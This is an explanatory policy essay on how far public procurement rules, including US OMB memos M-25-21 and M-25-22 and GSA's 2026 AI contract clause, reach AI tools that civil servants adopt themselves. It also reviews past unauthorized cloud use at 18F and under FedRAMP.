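# Can government procurement rules govern AI when civil servants adopt it themselves?

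## How procurement controls AI, and how staff obtain AI without it

Public procurement is how a government body acquires goods and services from outside suppliers. In most places the same rules cover pencils, school buses and software. They also cover most of the artificial intelligence (AI) that governments use, because few public bodies build their own. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI themselves.

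Many governments apply their AI rules at the point of purchase. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) cites Brazil, Singapore and Canada, where agencies must complete an impact assessment before they acquire certain AI tools. This approach assumes that any AI tool a government uses will pass through some kind of procurement, an assumption the paper qualifies with "in theory".

General-purpose chatbots have weakened that premise. A civil servant with a browser can open a free account in about a minute and use it to summarize a document, without anyone buying anything. Bottom-up adoption is when staff start using a tool on their own initiative, before or without a decision by their organization. An article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, argues that because such use is already part of everyday work, governance "has to begin at use" and cannot wait for a formal decision to adopt.

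### From stated need to signed contract

A purchase starts when an office identifies a need, such as a benefits office that wants software to sort incoming mail. The office works out the budget, timetable and risks, then publishes a tender, often a request for proposal, which sets out what it wants and invites suppliers to bid. A panel scores the bids. In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten evaluators on a past purchase scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project team's qualifications, then met to choose three candidates for a live demonstration. The city and the winner sign a contract that fixes the price and the period. If the city's lawyers raise these points, the contract also settles who owns the data and who pays if somebody sues over bias. Some city councils vote on every contract, while others never see them. The supplier then delivers, and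 the buyer monitors the work, pays, and eventually renews or ends the contract.

Controls on AI attach to this sequence at three points.

A risk assessment comes before the purchase. In *Retooling the Acquisition Gateway for Responsible AI* (2022), an essay for The Regulatory Review, Washburn University law professor David Rubenstein argued that agencies should be legally required to carry one out. He concedes that assessments slow purchasing but says this is partly their purpose. The agency is then meant to turn each risk it finds into a question for bidders in the tender. In US federal procurement, this order matters legally because agencies may judge bids only on criteria announced in the tender. If the tender doesn't mention explainability, the agency cannot mark a product down for being opaque. Agencies can put such questions to vendors through the AI FactSheet, a form that vendors fill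 in during procurement. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it covers training and testing data, performance, bias, inputs and outputs, so that the agency can judge whether the system suits the job.

An approved list controls the selection of AI by naming the suppliers or products that staff may buy or use. A list of suppliers constrains staff who buy AI, while a list of products can also constrain those who only use it. The British government's AI purchasing framework is a list of suppliers. *AI regulation by contract*, Sanchez-Graells's 2022 submission to the UK Parliament, describes it as a set of pre-screened vendors among whom public buyers can run simplified competitions. As for products, Microsoft's Copilot is the main approved AI tool in UK central government, and a small number of departments have approved ChatGPT Enterprise under strict criteria, according to the National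 Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026).

Contract clauses bind the vendor after signature. The GovAI Coalition, a grassroots group of American local governments, publishes a template agreement that requires the vendor to prepare an AI incident response plan, fix incidents and give the government a means to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to pick items from the coalition's templates instead of adopting them whole. Actual contracts often contain fewer such protections. The Federation of American Scientists analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate. It found that 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability.

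### Why scholars put their hopes in the buyer

One argument for governing AI through procurement is that a government, like any customer, can decline to buy a system it does not trust. It needs no new statute to do so.

Governments can also use procurement to obtain information about the AI they buy. Ben Dor and Coglianese (2021), in *Procurement as AI Governance*, describe officials who have to defend an algorithm in court or in public and find that the contractor claims its design as a trade secret. Because it is late to ask for information at that point, they recommend planning ahead and writing contracts that require the contractor to release what oversight will need. Rubenstein would go further and require contractors, as a condition of doing business with the government, to accept independent audits for certain classes of purchase and to waive trade secrecy where the government owes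 somebody an explanation.

A large enough customer can also change the market. Suppliers adapt their products to win government work, and the better practice may spread to the rest of the industry, which Ben Dor and Coglianese call a form of "soft law". Sharma and Adler (2024), in *The Power of the Collective Purse*, accept that a single locality can rarely dictate terms to a vendor but argue that localities acting together can, and give the GovAI Coalition as their example.

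In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) approach procurement through administrative law. They worry that a purchase can settle a policy question without anyone noticing. *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* in The Regulatory Review summarizes one of their cases, a tool for criminal sentencing. How to account for a defendant's gender was a policy choice, and the evidence suggested that the state had left it to the vendor. An agency that made such a choice openly would have to give reasons for it, and Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to do the same when the choice is built into a product they buy.

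Mulligan and Bamberger, Ben Dor and Coglianese, and Rubenstein all published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had in mind systems with a defined job, which a supplier sells to an institution and which no employee could obtain alone. The argument that procurement can govern AI is strong for those systems, but it depends on an institution buying them, and no institution buys anything when a civil servant opens a free account.

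### A purchase is one event, use goes on

Critics had found limits to procurement even for systems that governments do buy. In *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022), Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School argues that a tender lists requirements that can be tested on delivery, but no such test can settle whether a system is safe or lawful. Engineers call safety and lawfulness non-functional properties, meaning assessments of how a system performs in general. Kroll compares technical safeguards to smoke detectors, which protect a building only if there is also an evacuation plan and a fire service. He argues that an agency must build its own standing program, with staff, training, monitoring and maintenance.

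Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, is more pessimistic. In his 2022 submission, he argues that regulation by contract cannot work without three things: clear obligations, effective enforcement, and a public body able to set, monitor and enforce those obligations. He found that British guidance was too general to provide clear obligations and that British buyers lacked the digital skills to set, monitor and enforce them. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2024) calls the whole approach a "regulatory hallucination", meaning a plausible and confident answer that is wrong.

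Orla Lynskey, reviewing his article for Jotwell in December 2024, explains that regulation by contract relies on the purchasing office to discipline both the supplier and the department that will use the system. But the purchasing office normally works for that department, so it is poorly placed to police it. Procurement law gives the office little help because it applies mainly before the contract takes effect. Contract law does not fill the gap either. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law, points out that contracts bind only the parties who signed them. She adds in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that in US federal contracting, a contractor who objects to how the government uses its product must usually keep performing and seek a remedy later, normally in money.

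Sanchez-Graells proposes an independent authority that would approve every project to develop, buy or deploy AI in the public sector, at least until public bodies have built up their skills. This would address the conflict of interest but do less about bottom-up adoption, because an official with a free account has no project to submit.

Defenders of procurement have two replies, one stronger than the other. One is that a contract can allow for a product that keeps changing. *The urban right to AI* (2026) proposes that cities include terms on updates, drift, periodic review and triggers for decommissioning in their AI contracts. This partly answers Kroll's objection for systems under contract, but it does not address AI used without such a contract.

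Procurement was meant to work alongside other rules. When agencies took up social media, an earlier case of free online tools, the government combined purchasing controls with rules on conduct, data and records. Werfel (2013), in *Antideficiency Act Implications of Certain Online Terms of Service Agreements*, a White House budget office memorandum to all federal agencies, noted that agencies should already have policies requiring approval before an employee opened an agency account. In attached guidance, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, told agencies to make staff consult counsel before accepting any terms, to inventory the tools in use, and to check that inventory against a list of approved applications. By then, GSA and other agencies had negotiated amended terms with more than 50 companies that offered free services, covering security,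 federal recordkeeping and advance notice of changes. Agencies can therefore have an approved list and negotiated clauses for a free product, provided that some other rule directs staff to them.

The same episode shows how such a rule can fail. The memorandum followed a legal question from the Department of Commerce, which had discovered that one of its offices had been paying for a video service by purchase card for two years, on terms that federal law may have barred the office from accepting. Social media was an easier problem than chatbots because anyone can look for an agency's public video channel, whereas a chatbot conversation isn't publicly visible.

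### Seven routes to an official's desk

The reach of the three controls varies greatly with how a tool enters government. The table shows what happens under typical rules, though certain governments have closed some of the gaps.

| Route | Risk assessment before purchase | Approved list at selection | Contract clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tender | Yes, where the rules require one | Yes, if the body keeps one | Yes, open to negotiation |
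| Another body's contract | Often only the other body's, made for its own purposes | The existing contract tends to stand in for the list | The other body's clauses, often without new ones |
| Purchase card | Only if a separate technology review covers small purchases | Only if the card rules refer to it | The supplier's standard terms |
| Gift or free trial | Only if the body treats it as a purchase | Only if the list covers use as well as buying | The supplier's terms, or a gift agreement |
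| Consumer account | No | Only as a rule of staff conduct | Click-wrap terms accepted by the individual |
| AI feature added to software already owned | Done, if at all, before the feature existed | The software is already on it | Existing clauses, which may not cover AI |
| A contractor's own tools | No, unless the services contract calls for one | No, unless the contract extends it to the contractor | Only if the services contract restricts AI |

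In the second route, which buyers call "piggybacking", a city joins a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves months, but Johnson and colleagues found that the city often adds no terms of its own. A purchase card is a government payment card that staff use to make small purchases themselves. Each purchase must fall below a cost threshold, under which it skips competition or central review. Thresholds depend only on price, and the price of a chatbot subscription is a poor guide to what an employee will type into it.

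Donated software can escape procurement checks because it is not a purchase, even when its effects are serious and the agency knows about it. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how the New Orleans police used predictive software from the data company Palantir that the public learned about only in 2018. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual checks, including debate and approval by the city council.

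In the last two routes in the table, unlike the others, officials may obtain AI without doing anything. Johnson and colleagues report that vendors increasingly add AI features to existing contracts without notifying city staff. The National Audit Office reports that Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace now include AI tools by default, and that other mainstream products run AI in the background, where users may not notice it. When a consultant uses a chatbot to draft a report for a ministry, the ministry is not a party to the consultant's agreement with the chatbot's supplier, so it can govern that use only through its own contract with the consultant. Tillipman describes a similar layering in defense work, where a separate commercial agreement between the AI developer and the main contractor may govern how the military can use a model.

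Unapproved use is work use of an AI tool that the organization has not authorized. Many sources call it "shadow AI", after the older term "shadow IT" for any unauthorized technology. Approval is separate from purchase. A department can review and authorize a free tool, as agencies did with social media, and staff who then use it are within the rules. An employee who buys a subscription by card may still be using the tool without approval. AI features inside authorized software are harder to classify, because the organization approved the product without considering the feature.

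### One letter, two accounts

An invented example shows what changes when someone does the same work through different accounts. An official at a US federal agency receives a confidential ten-page letter from a company and wants a one-page summary. She has no authority to sign contracts.

On Monday she uses an enterprise account, which a supplier provides under a contract with the agency. The agency's contracting officer agreed to the contract's terms, while she agreed only to the agency's rules for staff. Suppose the contract bars the supplier from training its models on the agency's data, gives the agency's administrators access to the log of prompts and answers, and requires the supplier to delete material on request. If she should not have pasted in the letter, an administrator can find the entry, see what she pasted, preserve whatever records law requires, and have the supplier delete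 the rest. An enterprise account under a carelessly written contract might offer none of these protections.

On Tuesday the system is down and she opens a consumer account, accepting the supplier's standard public terms by clicking, without negotiation. American courts have generally enforced such "click-wrap" agreements whether or not the user read them. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Online Terms of Service Agreements with Open-Ended Indemnification Clauses* (2012) that an employee without contracting authority who clicks "I agree" makes an unauthorized commitment, which creates no binding obligation for the United States.

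That protects the Treasury but not the letter. If the agency is not a party to the agreement, it has no obvious rights under it either, and at most the official has a contract with the supplier. In the example, the supplier holds the log, and the official can see her own history when she signs in. She can delete the conversation, but the public terms determine how long the supplier keeps copies and what it may do with them. The agency can instruct her to delete it, or write to the supplier and ask, though it has no contract clause to cite. If she used an office computer, the agency's network records may show that she visited the site on Tuesday morning, without showing what she typed.

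Using a purchase card would change the legal position but make little practical difference. Cardholders do have authority to contract. By the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning, a cardholder who agrees to cover the supplier's losses without limit therefore breaks the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. Federal purchasing rules now include a clause, *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* (2013), that makes such promises in click-wrap terms unenforceable, and a companion rule, *Unenforceability of unauthorized obligations in micro-purchases*, applies it automatically to the smallest purchases. The clause does not change the supplier's terms on data.

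### Four questions to ask of a control

We can compare the two days by asking whether each control applied to the use of AI, whether people followed it, whether it detected the use, and whether it could correct the result.

On Monday the contract applied. The official may still have broken the rules, because approving a tool does not mean approving every document that staff might put into it. The log recorded the letter, but this counts as detection only if somebody reads the log. The agency could have the text deleted, but if the summary was wrong and the error is already in a briefing for the head of the agency, a person who knows the letter has to correct the briefing.

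When an official starts using a public AI tool on her own, no procurement control applies, so she hasn't broken one. A rule on staff conduct or confidential data probably does apply, but she may have ignored it or never heard of it. Her department then depends on network monitoring, a colleague or her own admission to detect the use, and it can correct problems only as far as the supplier's public terms allow.

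Stricter wording in future contracts will not help if a control never applied. If staff ignored a control that did apply, they may need training or a better official tool. When a network block or a privacy complaint brings a case to light, the discovery should be credited to that control, even if a procurement rule was in force at the time.

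## The United States federal rules on buying AI, 2025 to 2026

Three documents contain most of the binding rules on how US federal agencies buy and use AI. On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on acquiring AI and memorandum M-25-21 on using it. The third document is contract clause 552.239-7001, which the General Services Administration (GSA) put into effect on October 19, 2026. How far each document applies to a civil servant who signs up for a chatbot on her own depends on a few words about its scope.

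### What M-25-22 asks of a purchase

M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB director Russell Vought, 2025), applies to AI systems and services "acquired by or on behalf of" agencies. When an agency defines its needs, it must bring together staff from several offices, identify the system's foreseeable uses, and make an initial judgment about whether any is likely to be high-impact, a label explained below. Where practicable, the tender must disclose a likely high-impact use so that vendors know what documentation they will have to supply. Before choosing a product, the agency must test the candidates as far as it can.

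The contract then has to cover intellectual property, privacy, protection against dependence on one vendor, and compliance with M-25-21, among other subjects. The full list is in *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), a plain-text copy in AGORA's archive of AI policies. The agency must also be able to keep evaluating the system, for instance every quarter, and the vendor should not have access to the test data.

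Under M-25-22, contracts should also permanently bar the vendor from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI unless the agency explicitly consents. This term addresses a common worry that text an official types into a chatbot will be used to train someone else's model. But the duty falls on the agency, which has to write the term into a contract. A supplier with no contract has no duty to the agency under the memorandum, which also does not restrict what employees type into a chatbot.

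Two exemptions narrow the scope further. One covers common commercial products with AI embedded in them, which Congress excluded in the Advancing American AI Act. To apply it, an agency asks whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. Vought's example of an exempt product is ordinary word processing software that suggests text or corrects spelling. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably not be exempt, and a chatbot fails the second test.

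Office software with a built-in chat assistant is harder to classify, because whether M-25-22 covers the assistant probably depends on how the supplier packages it. If the agency pays separately for the assistant, it is buying something whose main purpose is AI, and the memorandum should apply. If the supplier switches on the same assistant inside a suite the agency already has, the suite still has substantial other purposes, and the exemption probably holds.

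The other exemption covers AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing work for the government. Vought expected contractors to use AI increasingly in ways the government might not foresee, and told agencies to consider whether a tender should require contractors to disclose that use. M-25-22 has no matching provision for an agency's own staff.

### Does a free sign-up count as an acquisition?

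The scope section of M-25-22 does not define "acquired". In ordinary English a person can acquire something without paying for it, so one could argue that an official who opens a free account for her work has acquired an AI service on her agency's behalf.

Acquisition has a narrower legal meaning. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines it as obtaining supplies or services by contract, with appropriated funds, through purchase or lease. A free account uses no appropriated funds, and an employee without contracting authority cannot make a contract for the United States. M-25-22 applies to contracts awarded under solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to options exercised on older contracts after that date. A free sign-up involves neither. Vought also wrote that the memorandum "primarily concerns the deliberate acquisition of AI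 systems".

A free sign-up is therefore very unlikely to be an acquisition under M-25-22. Even if it were one, the rules would achieve little, because nobody can assemble a team, write a tender, test the bids and negotiate terms for an account that one person opens in a minute.

In 2025 AI companies offered agencies enterprise chatbots for one dollar. Even at that price, an agency that accepts the offer makes an acquisition, so M-25-22 applies if the other conditions hold. It does not apply when an employee uses the free version of the same chatbot, because that is not an acquisition.

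The rules that M-25-22 replaced would not have closed this gap, because they also applied only when an agency acquired AI. The Biden administration's OMB issued those rules in September 2024 as M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. M-24-18 had separate provisions on generative AI and on biometric systems, whereas M-25-22 leaves both to playbooks that OMB was to write later. We can't use M-24-18 to judge how well stricter purchasing rules work, because its contract requirements applied to solicitations from March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded it eleven days later.

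### M-25-21 applies to use, whether or not anyone bought anything

M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, is the best evidence that federal policy addresses AI that civil servants adopt themselves. It covers AI that agencies develop or use as well as AI that they acquire. It therefore applies when an official uses a free chatbot to summarize a letter for work, which M-25-22 does not cover.

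The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gave each agency 270 days, until the end of December 2025, to write a policy on generative AI that sets out acceptable uses and establishes safeguards and oversight. This is the part of the federal rules that most directly addresses officials who adopt AI tools themselves. An agency can use its policy to ban consumer accounts, allow them for public information only, or direct staff to an approved tool. OMB left that choice to the agencies, so the rules for individual officials vary between departments.

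Agencies must also compile an inventory of their AI use cases at least once a year, send it to OMB and publish a version of it. Each entry is a purpose, such as sorting incoming mail, and can belong in the inventory even if the tool was free.

The third requirement is a set of minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. Vought lists these interests in a footnote to M-25-22, and they include civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and critical government services; human life; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets. The footnote uses "the primary basis", while M-25-21 uses "a principal basis", which is broader because a decision can have several principal bases. For high-impact uses, an agency must test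 the AI before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, keep human oversight, offer affected people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users. Agencies had until April 2026 to do this for uses already under way. They must stop any use that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Suppose the official's ten-page letter is a company's appeal against losing a license. The AI's output is a principal basis for her decision if she rejects the appeal based on a chatbot's summary alone, but hardly so if she uses the summary to find the relevant pages, then reads them and decides. The tool, the account and the price are the same in both cases, so a purchasing office can't settle the question in advance for a general-purpose chatbot. That is presumably why M-25-22 calls only for an "initial determination" of whether a system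 is likely to have high-impact uses.

The test also does not cover much of the risk in consumer accounts, because it applies to how people use the output and not to what they enter. An official who pastes in a list of patients to have it alphabetized makes no decision about anybody, so her use is not high-impact, even though she has disclosed their names to an outside company. Only the agency's generative AI policy and the older rules on privacy and records address that disclosure.

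M-25-21 therefore does well on the first of the four questions, whether a control applied, and less well on the others. An agency cannot list a use it does not know about, and the person best placed to report unapproved use is the one who would get into trouble for it. The safeguards have the same problem, because they take effect only once somebody recognizes a use as high-impact. Agencies have had trouble with both listing uses and recognizing high-impact ones, even with tools they knew about. The Department of Agriculture's inventory was incomplete, and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not apply the high-impact label to chatbots it had approved for clinicians. On correction, M-25-21 lets an agency stop its own staff from using a tool, but the agency needs a contract to have any rights against the tool's supplier.

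### How GSA rewrote its clause between March and October 2026

M-25-22 specifies which subjects a contract must cover but leaves the wording to agencies. GSA set out to supply standard wording. Its wording matters outside GSA because the whole government uses contracts that GSA runs. The largest program is the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that any federal agency can use to order from commercial suppliers.

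The first public draft of the clause appeared on March 6, 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to insert it in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". According to JD Supra's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), that phrase covered both AI that a contractor provided to the government and AI that the contractor used to perform the work. The clause would have covered a consulting firm whose analysts drafted reports with a chatbot. The March draft went further than any other version toward governing AI that nobody in government had ordered, but only for contractors.

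Industry objected strongly to the clause. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, Kramarczyk and Robbins list the main complaints as its broad scope, its ban on foreign AI components that extended to open-source data and research, and the unlimited license the government would receive. GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and left the clause out of the next updates to the Schedule.

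On June 17 GSA published a second draft, which narrowed the rule to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The official notice, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft exempted embedded and incidental LLM functions. The draft also protected material that a contractor had created before the contract, and it kept a ban on training with government data. GSA received more than 75 comments, and the software company Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule.

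GSA issued the final clause at the end of September in memorandum RGO-2026-01. The clause is a class deviation, an authorized departure from the agency's acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts. This let GSA use it before formal rulemaking, which is still to come. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. Unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, it does not cover AI that a contractor uses internally without delivering it to the government or giving the government access to it. The final clause therefore drops most of what the March version would have done about AI the government did not order.

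The final clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to bring it into the Schedule through an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6, according to the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This was only a planned date, so the clause may not have reached Schedule contracts in November. Even a refresh released on time does not bind every supplier on the same day. GSA sends existing contract holders a mass modification, and the new terms bind each company once it accepts, as the consultancy Federal Schedules notes of an earlier refresh. An agency that ordered a chatbot through the Schedule in late 2026 would have had to check whether the supplier's contract included the clause.

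### What the final clause does for a chatbot under contract

The clause applies when the government is procuring a chatbot, an AI agent, an "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" or something similar, the LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into it or comes out of it. The clause is automatically removed if the government neither requires nor uses the product's LLM functions and they process no government data. These conditions, which Wiley Rein sets out, make the clause broader than M-25-22 in one respect. The memorandum may exempt a common office suite with an AI assistant, but the GSA clause can cover the suite once staff use the assistant on their documents. Whether the clause applies therefore depends partly on what employees do, which is unusual for a purchasing rule. The clause still has to be in the contract for the suite, and many agencies signed those contracts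 before the clause existed.

Government data means, roughly, everything the government submits to the LLM and everything the LLM generates in return. The contractor may give hosting, support and security companies access to this data only as far as the contract work requires. When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the data and document the deletion in writing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the deletion requirement extends to fine-tuned model weights, indexes, caches and backups, which can retain traces of a deleted document.

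The clause also uses a newer idea, "government usage context", meaning records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A month of questions about shipping routes might reveal an office's work, even though a single question may not. Tillipman, who had proposed a similar test at a GSA listening session in July, told Will for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) that the definition helps clarify the line between protecting sensitive information and making a product unworkable. The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to consumer accounts. If a hundred officials at one agency use a free chatbot, its supplier holds the same revealing pattern of questions, and the clause does not protect it.

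The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. It must also report, within seven calendar days, a material change that makes the model more biased, weakens its guardrails, or degrades its performance or truthfulness. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so Zava warns buyers not to mistake the notice for advance warning. Under a separate provision, a contractor planning to replace a model must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one.

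Both deadlines concern the contractor's conduct. If an official pastes in a file she was not allowed to share, and the contractor handles it as agreed, the contractor does not have to give either notice. But the clause also requires the contractor to provide, through a documented interface, a summary of what the system recorded as it worked, including an administrative audit trail. An agency that reads the trail has a real chance of noticing misuse by its staff, though how much the summary reveals depends on what the system records. If a capability is missing at the start of the contract, the clause allows time to develop it.

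When terms conflict, the clause also takes precedence over the contractor's policies, terms of service and click-wrap agreements, including any that a user accepts on screen after the agency has signed. GSA had been moving in this direction for more than a decade. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Class Deviation Takes Aim at Commercial Terms* (2015) describes an earlier deviation that put the government's terms ahead of commercial ones and limited the effect of click-wrap. This is useful protection for an employee with an enterprise account, because she cannot waive the agency's terms by clicking through a pop-up.

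These protections depend on the contract including GSA's clause. Alston & Bird notes that GSA drafted the clause for its own government-wide contracts. An agency that negotiates directly with an AI company gets the protections only if it writes something similar into the agreement. During the summer consultation, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA adopted much of that idea for subcontractors, whose duties now depend on whether they handle government data. But these duties arise only under a signed contract, so they don't apply when an employee copies the same data into a free account.

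### Clicking "I agree" and paying by card

Different rules apply when a federal employee accepts click-wrap terms, depending on whether the employee has authority to contract and whether the agency is acquiring anything.

Most employees have no authority to bind the United States, so, as the Office of Legal Counsel concluded, their click does not bind it. An official with that authority could make the commitment binding by ratifying it afterwards, but would seldom have reason to do so for a free account with unfavorable terms. An unauthorized employee's click can therefore hardly count as the "explicit agency consent" that M-25-22 requires before a vendor trains on agency data. This gives the agency little protection in practice, because the consent rule operates through contract terms and here there are none. A supplier whose public terms allow training will treat the employee's text like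 any other user's.

A purchase cardholder does have authority to buy, up to a limit. The usual limit is the federal micro-purchase threshold, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on October 1, 2025. Below it, an agency can buy without seeking competing quotes if the price is reasonable. An office could buy 62 one-year chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month each, for a total of $14,880, and stay under the threshold.

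Micro-purchases require almost no contract clauses. The rule on unauthorized obligations applies to them automatically, but it strikes out only the government's promise to cover the supplier's losses and leaves the terms on training, storage and deletion in place. The GSA clause would override conflicting data terms, but agencies don't have to include it in open-market micro-purchases.

The card is only a way to pay, so it does not determine which terms apply. A cardholder can also use it to place an order under an existing Schedule contract, and that contract's clauses then apply to the order, including the AI clause if the supplier has accepted it. Two offices could pay the same company the same amount by card and have quite different rights over their data, depending on whether they ordered under such a contract. Agencies can reduce the difference with their own rules, such as forbidding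 card purchases of software from public websites or requiring the chief information officer to review each one.

### The four rules applied to four ways of getting a chatbot

The table applies to civilian agencies outside the intelligence community, and only to systems that are not part of national security. "Unauthorized obligations" refers to the purchasing rule on promises to cover a supplier's losses.

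| Rule | Enterprise account | Card-bought subscription | Consumer account | Feature embedded in existing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (acquisition) | Applies to contracts from solicitations since September 30, 2025, and to later renewals | An acquisition, but usually without the solicitation on which most duties depend | Does not apply | Exempt if the product is common, commercial and has substantial non-AI purposes |
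| M-25-21 (use) | Applies | Applies, if the agency knows of the use | Applies, but the agency often won't know of the use | Applies in principle, but staff may not notice that they are using AI |
| GSA clause 552.239-7001 | Applies if the agency buys through a GSA contract that contains it | Only if the order goes through such a contract | Does not apply | Applies if the contract contains it, the LLM is a material feature and government data passes through it |
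| Unauthorized obligations | Voids the promise and leaves other terms alone | Same, automatically | No purchase for it to govern; the click does not bind the government if the employee lacks authority | Voids the promise in terms that come with software under contract |

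## Unauthorized cloud software at 18F and under FedRAMP

Federal agencies faced an earlier version of this problem in the 2010s, when cloud services became common. A cloud service is software or computing capacity that a supplier runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet. Staff could sign up for many of these services on a website, much as they now do for chatbots.

The main federal control on the use of such services is the authorization to operate (ATO). Before an information system runs, a senior official must review its security and formally accept the remaining risk. The requirement does not depend on price, so in principle it covers tools that purchasing rules miss. Auditors have checked compliance in one small office and across the government.

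### 18F and its 100 unapproved tools

18F was a digital team inside the General Services Administration (GSA). The Obama administration set it up after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov and recruited most of its staff from outside government. Like the rest of GSA, 18F had to get new software and cloud services approved by the agency's IT office, which reviewed their security, legal terms and accessibility. Information systems also needed an authorization to operate (ATO).

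In February 2017 GSA's inspector general concluded that 18F had "routinely disregarded and circumvented" basic security policies. It found that 86% of the software 18F used lacked approval, according to the evaluation's summary (GSA OIG, 2017). Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017) gives the count as 100 of 116 tools, including Hackpad for sharing data, Pingdom for monitoring websites and Hootsuite for managing Twitter accounts. 18F also ran 18 information systems, and none had a proper ATO for the whole period from June 2015 to mid-July 2016. At least two of them held personal information.

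18F ignored purchasing controls as well. It entered into IT contracts and other agreements worth more than $24.8 million without the required approval from GSA's chief information officer. Because the approval rule clearly covered those deals, closing gaps in the purchasing rules would not have been enough to make 18F comply.

The inspector general came across the security violations while examining 18F's business operations. One violation involved the workplace messaging service Slack, and in May 2016 the inspector general issued an alert about it and began the wider evaluation. Federal Times' *IG: 18F continues to operate outside GSA security policies* reports that the 116 tools came from 18F's own inventory. The inspectors could calculate a percentage because 18F had kept this list.

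18F said it had vetted the tools itself. Its senior officials had created their own process for assessing and authorizing systems, and its director of infrastructure had appointed himself its security officer. An 18F employee told Nextgov that the evaluation had "nothing to do with security and a tremendous amount to do with compliance", and that the inspectors had never assessed how well 18F vetted low-risk tools. Aaron Snow, a co-founder of 18F, said the extra steps had slowed the team down and cost taxpayers money without making its systems much safer.

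This defense has some merit, since a missing approval does not show that a tool was unsafe. But the Slack case weakens it, because 18F misjudged its own incident. 18F blamed a configuration error and wrote publicly that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had improperly shared personal information. GSA's IT office, which was outside the team, then looked more closely and found that unauthorized users had been able to see some of this information.

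GSA management agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. One was to identify all of 18F's information systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA IG*, and another was to train senior leaders in their security responsibilities. The inspector general had blamed both GSA's chief information officer and 18F's managers for the breakdown, so the remedies covered both offices. A GSA spokesman told Fox News that the issues "were promptly addressed", but this is the agency's own account and does not show how many of the 100 tools GSA later approved or how many 18F gave up.

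### Fifteen of 24 agencies went outside FedRAMP

18F was an unusual office, with a mission to work faster than the agency around it. But large departments also used cloud services that had not gone through FedRAMP, the required federal program.

OMB created that program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), in December 2011, and GSA runs it. FedRAMP was meant to spare each agency from examining the same cloud service from scratch. Under the original process, an independent assessor tested the service against a common set of security requirements, and either an agency or a board of chief information officers from three departments reviewed the results. Other agencies could reuse the evidence, but each still had to decide for itself whether to accept the risk. OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP by June 2014 for all cloud services except private clouds that serve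 one organization from inside federal facilities.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 major agencies in 2018 and published the results in *Cloud Computing Security* (December 2019). Fifteen agencies reported using cloud services that lacked FedRAMP authorization. One of them used 90 such services, and the other 14 used a combined 157. Seven agencies said they used only authorized services, and two did not answer.

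GAO also asked 83 suppliers, of which 47 responded. Of those, 31 said that agencies had used some of their services without FedRAMP authorization during fiscal 2017, and one counted 30 such services. GAO warned that the answers could not represent all the suppliers it had asked. They are still a useful check, because a supplier can see customers whom an agency's head office may have missed.

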